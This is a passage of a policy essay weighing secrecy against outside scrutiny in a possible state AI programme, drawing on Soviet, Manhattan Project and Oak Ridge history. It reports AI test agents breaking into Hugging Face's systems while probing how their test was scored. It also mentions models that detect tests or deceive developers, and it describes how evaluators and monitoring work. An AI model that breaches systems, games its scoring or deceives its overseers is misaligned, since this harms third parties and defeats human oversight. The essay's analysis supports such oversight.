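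He accepts that security would slow research, but argues that America would do better to progress at 90 percent of its current speed and keep the results than to lose everything at once. The 10 percent slowdown is only an illustration, and the conclusion also depends on how fast the rival can progress without stealing.

Suppose American laboratories would make one year's progress in a year, and security slows them by a share *c*. A rival would make *r* years' progress in the same time by its own work. Suppose also that unlimited theft would let the rival keep pace exactly, and that security stops a share *s* of this gain from theft. The American lead then grows each year by

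*s*(1 − *c* − *r*)

If the American programme slows by 10 percent, its security stops 80 percent of theft, and its rival can move at half the original American speed without stealing, the American lead grows by 0.32 years, or almost four months, every year. If the rival can move at 90 percent of the original American speed without stealing, the lead does not grow, however good the security is. If the rival is faster than that, the slowdown reduces the existing lead.

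Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. This could mean that China steals most of what it needs, in which case locking the laboratories would help a great deal. Or Chinese researchers could be nearly as fast on their own, or could learn enough from published models and American models' answers, which a locked laboratory would not prevent. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing weights, but this is not an estimate of how much of China's progress comes from theft.

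Aschenbrenner also argues that security is good for safety. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months to check a dangerous system, but a lead of one or two months would be too short for that. Security also keeps terrorists and rogue states from running a stolen model without its safeguards. These are serious points, and critics of the Soviet state sometimes overlook the equivalent benefit of keeping bomb designs from other countries. But a lead improves safety only if the country ahead is willing to use it that way.

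Aschenbrenner's main historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements, which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurements that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans chose heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their project. That is probably too strong, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and army officials seem to have decided that purer graphite would cost too much.

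The graphite story also supports the opposite case. Bothe had no foreign measurement to check his own against, so secrecy left a serious mistake uncorrected. That helped America because Bothe worked for Germany. In a compartmentalised American programme, a researcher with a wrong result about a model's safety could be just as isolated from the colleague who had the right one.

### The case for outside critics

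Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, worries that a very small group would decide whether a secret system was safe. His AI Futures Project essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build even stronger systems, with only a few dozen people responsible for checking whether it has the goals its developers intended.

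An even smaller group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one could leak. Kokotajlo also expects the company to tell the president early, so that if an employee later raised the alarm, the president would consider the employee a traitor and disregard the warning.

Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the best systems can do and to see the developers' argument for why they are safe, but he does not want to publish the weights. He would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the company is using internally, and would let staff criticise the safety argument publicly without anyone vetting what they say. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

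He estimates the number of people looking for problems, not the number of problems they would find. Many outsiders would probably repeat one another's tests, and some faults would be visible only in training records they could not see. But a few dozen tired people who want their project to succeed could easily miss something important. The Soviet reactor designers were competent but still misjudged how dangerous their control rods were.

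Kokotajlo thinks openness would do little harm to security because China would learn the main facts through spying anyway. This is plausible for a system's abilities but much less certain for its safety tests, which can reveal how developers trained it. He used to think that openness would make the race worse, but now thinks that rivals will go as fast as they can regardless.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western governments merged the competing companies into a single project. The project would have no Western competitor to race against, but fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose malpractice. It would be harder to break into, but thieves would have a stronger reason to try. The paper tentatively concludes that a merger would be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, and advises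 anyone who is very confident that a merger would be good to be less confident.

A government could impose secrecy on several competing laboratories without merging them, much as the Soviet army used competing design bureaus. This would preserve some criticism, as long as each laboratory had a reason to examine the others' work and enough access to do it.

Forethought also gives a reason to doubt that a larger lead would make a state programme more careful. Politicians who created the project to beat China might struggle to explain why it should stop when it was ahead. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. Clayton's remark to the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" is consistent with this worry.

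### Vetting under law

Someone who favours strict security could reasonably object that lawful vetting is not terror. An American who failed a background check would look for another job, whereas a Soviet engineer who came under suspicion in 1938 might be shot. American courts and journalists can also challenge what officials classify. Defence contractors already vet their staff and divide up their work for secrecy, and many still build good weapons. On this view, Soviet research suffered because the state killed and imprisoned researchers, and a law-bound state could use the same security measures without the same harm.

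The best way to test whether the Soviet record applies to a state AI programme is to look at a programme that had tight secrecy but no purges. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, was one, and people who want a state AI programme often ask for another Manhattan Project.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, enforced a strict need-to-know rule. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. Congress also knew very little, apart from a few leaders whom officials told in 1944. Kokotajlo points out that officials kept the project secret from Congress more successfully than from Moscow.

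Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was an exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff could hear about problems in any part of the laboratory. Groves disliked it but let it continue. The laboratory needed such discussion because the physics, the explosives and the metalwork affected one another. In the laboratory's first weeks, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer suggested squeezing the plutonium with explosives, but most of his colleagues thought the idea unpromising. A year later, when the simpler design turned out not to work with plutonium, the laboratory reorganised itself around his idea.

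The colloquium also gave spies a chance to learn more. But Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union, worked on that design themselves, so they would have known the most important secret even under a strict need-to-know rule.

In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman described being allowed to tell a group of technicians at Los Alamos why they were doing calculations for him. They had finished three problems in nine months. Once they knew the purpose, they invented better methods and, by Feynman's count, solved nine problems in three months, which is nine times as fast. Feynman was telling a good story thirty years later, and some of the improvement may have come from practice or new management. Still, it is a useful example of how secrecy can waste effort without frightening anyone.

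### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Feynman's story about the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, matters more for safety. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and saw workers moving large amounts of uranium solution. The army had not told them it could be dangerous. Some officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which lets a much smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction in solution. Radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though the solution would not have exploded like a bomb.

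Oppenheimer had colleagues calculate how much uranium the plant could safely store together, and he sent Feynman to explain the results. Feynman said the workers could not follow the rules safely unless they understood how the danger arose, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety if the army refused to tell them. An officer thought for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then changed how they stored the uranium.

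Compartmentalisation alone hid a deadly hazard from the people handling the material at Oak Ridge, where nobody kept quiet for fear of arrest. The operators at Chernobyl likewise knew a safety rule but not the reason for it. The comparison weakens the claim that only terror makes secrecy dangerous. It also shows that a laboratory in an open society could correct the problem quickly once someone noticed it. Segrè could carry knowledge from one site to another, Feynman could insist on an explanation, and the army could make an exception to its secrecy rules.

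The American project also made errors in vetting. In 1943 the army drafted Rossi Lomanitz, a young Berkeley physicist whom security officers suspected of communist ties, although his laboratory wanted to keep him. That July Groves overruled similar doubts about Oppenheimer because he considered him essential. Fuchs, who was a spy, came with the British delegation and passed the vetting. As in the Soviet project, a powerful patron could protect an important scientist, but less important ones had to leave.

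In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb counted against him. He was not imprisoned, and the government set the decision aside in 2022, long after his death. Even so, a lawful state had used vetting against a scientist partly because of his technical advice. Colleagues who later had doubts about a weapon could see that they might lose their own clearances if they spoke openly.

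The Manhattan Project is only one case, and in some ways an easy one. Its staff believed they were racing Hitler, which gave them a reason to accept secrecy. They worked under the strictest rules for about three years, and in August 1945 the government published a long technical account of their work. A secret AI programme might have no obvious finishing point. The physicists could also calculate many of the dangers. When some worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, they worked out that it would not. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to have equally serious arguments but fewer calculations to settle them.

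### The Soviet mechanisms one by one

Each way in which Soviet controls harmed research depended on particular conditions, and a state AI programme would share some of them.

| Mechanism | What it required in the Soviet Union | Would a state AI programme have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of people | Arrest, execution and forced labour | Not on that scale under law; refused clearances and resignations would cause smaller losses |
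| Fear of reporting | Punishment for failure, informers, and nobody to turn to outside the chain of command | Much weaker, but staff could fear losing their clearance or facing prosecution for a leak |
| Hidden hazards | Strict compartments and developers who inspected their own work | Yes, unless the programme makes exceptions for safety |
| Vetting errors | Secret files, suspicion of families and no real appeal | Yes, in a milder form, especially for foreign staff |
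| Paperwork | Ledgers for every secret paper, and for the ledgers themselves | Less clerical work, but long waits for access and approval |
| Ideological rulings | A party able to ban a theory and close laboratories | Unlikely for methods that visibly work; possible for safety findings |

An AI programme could lose good people without punishing anyone. Researchers who dislike constant monitoring can work elsewhere, and the most able will usually have the best offers. Part of Aschenbrenner's answer is to limit their freedom to leave, which would keep existing staff but might discourage others from joining. Many AI researchers are foreign, so a rule based on nationality could exclude far more talent than occasional mistakes about individuals' loyalty would.

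People would be much less afraid to report problems than in 1938, but fewer of them might be able to. Kokotajlo expects that a company with AGI could do its research with fewer people than earlier secret projects needed. A Soviet reactor had thousands of designers, builders and operators, and several of them spotted its faults. If only 30 people understand a dangerous AI system, even mild pressure to stay quiet could silence everyone who has noticed a particular problem.

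The table's last row is the hardest to judge. An official can see whether an AI model writes working software, just as Beria could see whether a bomb exploded, so officials are unlikely to ban a successful training method for ideological reasons. Safety is harder to demonstrate. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. If a researcher reports that a system is deceiving its developers, an official who wants to use it can find an expert who disagrees, and no test as clear as a bomb explosion can settle the dispute before it is too late to prevent harm.

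In another example from Kokotajlo, an advanced model produces research that is politically very inconvenient for the government. Officials could retrain it until it stops producing such findings. They might believe they were only correcting an error, and the retrained model's answers would support that belief. This could make the programme's most useful source of advice less honest on exactly the questions where its leaders were wrong, though it would not destroy a whole science as Lysenko did.

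### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Outsiders had examined a serious failure at a leading company and published their findings within weeks, which no Soviet ministry allowed after a reactor accident.

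But the incident had also affected another company, Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not easily have kept it secret. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. A state laboratory with no internet connection would probably have prevented the break-in, but it might also have kept the agents' behaviour secret, and other laboratories would then have lost a warning about their own systems.

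The failure happened long before a model's public release, when outside testers used to get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version could not have caught it. A model can do harm while a company is still using it internally. Its safety also depends on how staff monitor it, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of evaluation, but the timing of the July incident supports the argument.

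Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

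Six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block their reports. It can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's design, and METR can tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrower reviews.

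OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged a model to work against its developers, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has already tried during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are simply unfavourable.

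In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the promised employee-level access. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that is particularly important for people who want to report a problem. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that only its employees have.

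Six people may be too few. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, compares them with the teams that inspect large banks. He thinks they will spend most of their time trying to keep up with Anthropic's documents. John Strand, who runs another security firm, calls the arrangement the best news he has seen all week. Both could be right, because six good researchers may find important faults and still leave most of the company unexamined.

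These arrangements are also voluntary, so a company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the evaluators' access. As oversight, they are better than the Soviet system, in which the weapons ministry inspected its own reactors, but weaker than a regulator with a legal right to enter and the power to stop work.

### Keeping both security and criticism

A state programme could apply the same idea using reviewers with security clearance. They would see the weights, training records and failed tests without making them public. They could report in full to a cleared group of legislators and publish a shorter version. They would have no stake in finishing the project, so they might ask questions that its staff had stopped asking.

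Such reviewers would need protection from the people they were reviewing. If the head of the programme could withdraw their clearance, they might lose it for writing a critical report. Oppenheimer's case shows that this danger exists under a lawful government. A separate body could choose the reviewers and decide on their clearance, with a right of appeal. Some reviewers would also have to be sceptical of the programme, since vetting that favoured loyal supporters would produce uncritical reports.

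The strictest security plans would make it harder to spot hazards that span compartments. At RAND's level 5, nobody may work in more than one top compartment, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the rules allow no exceptions even when critical operations are in trouble. Under such rules, Segrè and Feynman might never have reached Oak Ridge. A programme at that level would need a few people to look for hazards across compartments. They would be attractive targets for spies, but without them nobody below the top leadership could see how one team's work endangers another's.

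Staff also need a way to report danger without breaking the law. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, where Groves delayed it, and Truman apparently never saw it. The signatories did not go to prison, but protection from punishment was not enough to get the petition through, because the people who controlled the channels disagreed with it.

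A better channel would send reports to someone outside the programme who had to record and answer each one. The final recipient could not be the president if, as Kokotajlo expects, the president had already approved the secrecy. A congressional committee or an independent inspector would be safer. The law would have to protect employees' clearances as well as their jobs, since losing clearance could end a career in secret work, as it could for Soviet engineers in the 1970s.

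After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin saw signs that Congress might have veto-proof majorities for protecting AI whistleblowers and for having incidents reported to it. He thought both parties were more likely to agree to make companies secure their model weights. If only the security measures passed, researchers would face more penalties for talking without gaining a safe way to give a warning.

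Warning people about a hazard without revealing a secret is also harder in AI than it was at Oak Ridge. The army could tell workers how to store uranium without telling them how to build a bomb. If researchers discover that a new training method makes models hide their intentions, they may have to describe the method for the warning to be useful. A cleared reviewer could pass the warning to other teams in the same programme, but the government would still have to decide whether to tell a foreign laboratory that might be about to make the same mistake.
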